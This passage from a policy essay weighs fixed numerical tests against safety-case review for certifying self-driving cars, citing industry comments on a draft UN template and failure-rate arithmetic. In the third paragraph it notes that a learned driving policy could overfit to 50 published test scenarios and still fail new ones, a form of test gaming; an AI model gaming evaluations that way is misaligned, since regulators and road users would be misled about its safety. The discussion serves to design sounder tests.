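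The best argument for numerical tests is that a thorough process can still produce an unsafe car. In comments on the draft UN template, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, argues that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the reviewer's judgement. It points out that the draft did not define how to measure a careful human driver or how many test scenarios would be enough. Two authorities could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

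The alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft describes, and that heavy documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow improvements. It wants companies to be able to make small changes to the operating domain without full recertification. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but a company that releases software every few weeks can't wait months for each decision.

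The best argument for process review is that nobody has a test that covers the whole task. The alliance itself quotes NHTSA as saying the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". A fixed test is also a poor measure of a learned policy if developers can train on it. Reinforcement learning is particularly good at finding behaviour that earns a high score, so a policy could learn the 50 published scenarios and still fail on a new one. Regulators can reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and keeping some secret, though manufacturers then lose some of the certainty that Morrison promises.

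A test also needs enough trials to catch rare failures. If a car fails to stop for one school bus in 50, a test with ten buses would miss the problem 82 percent of the time, while a test with 300 would miss it about 0.2 percent of the time. Simulation makes 300 trials easy to run, but the regulator then needs evidence that the simulated buses are realistic, so it must again review the company's methods.

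For hazards that regulators can already name, such as school buses and closed lanes, a repeatable test is a better minimum requirement than a safety case. The law is clear, the correct response is easy to recognise, and the company can repeat the test on every new version. A demanding test before release might have caught the school-bus fault that remained after Waymo's software update. A safety case is more useful for hazards that have no test yet, because the company must state its assumptions about them.
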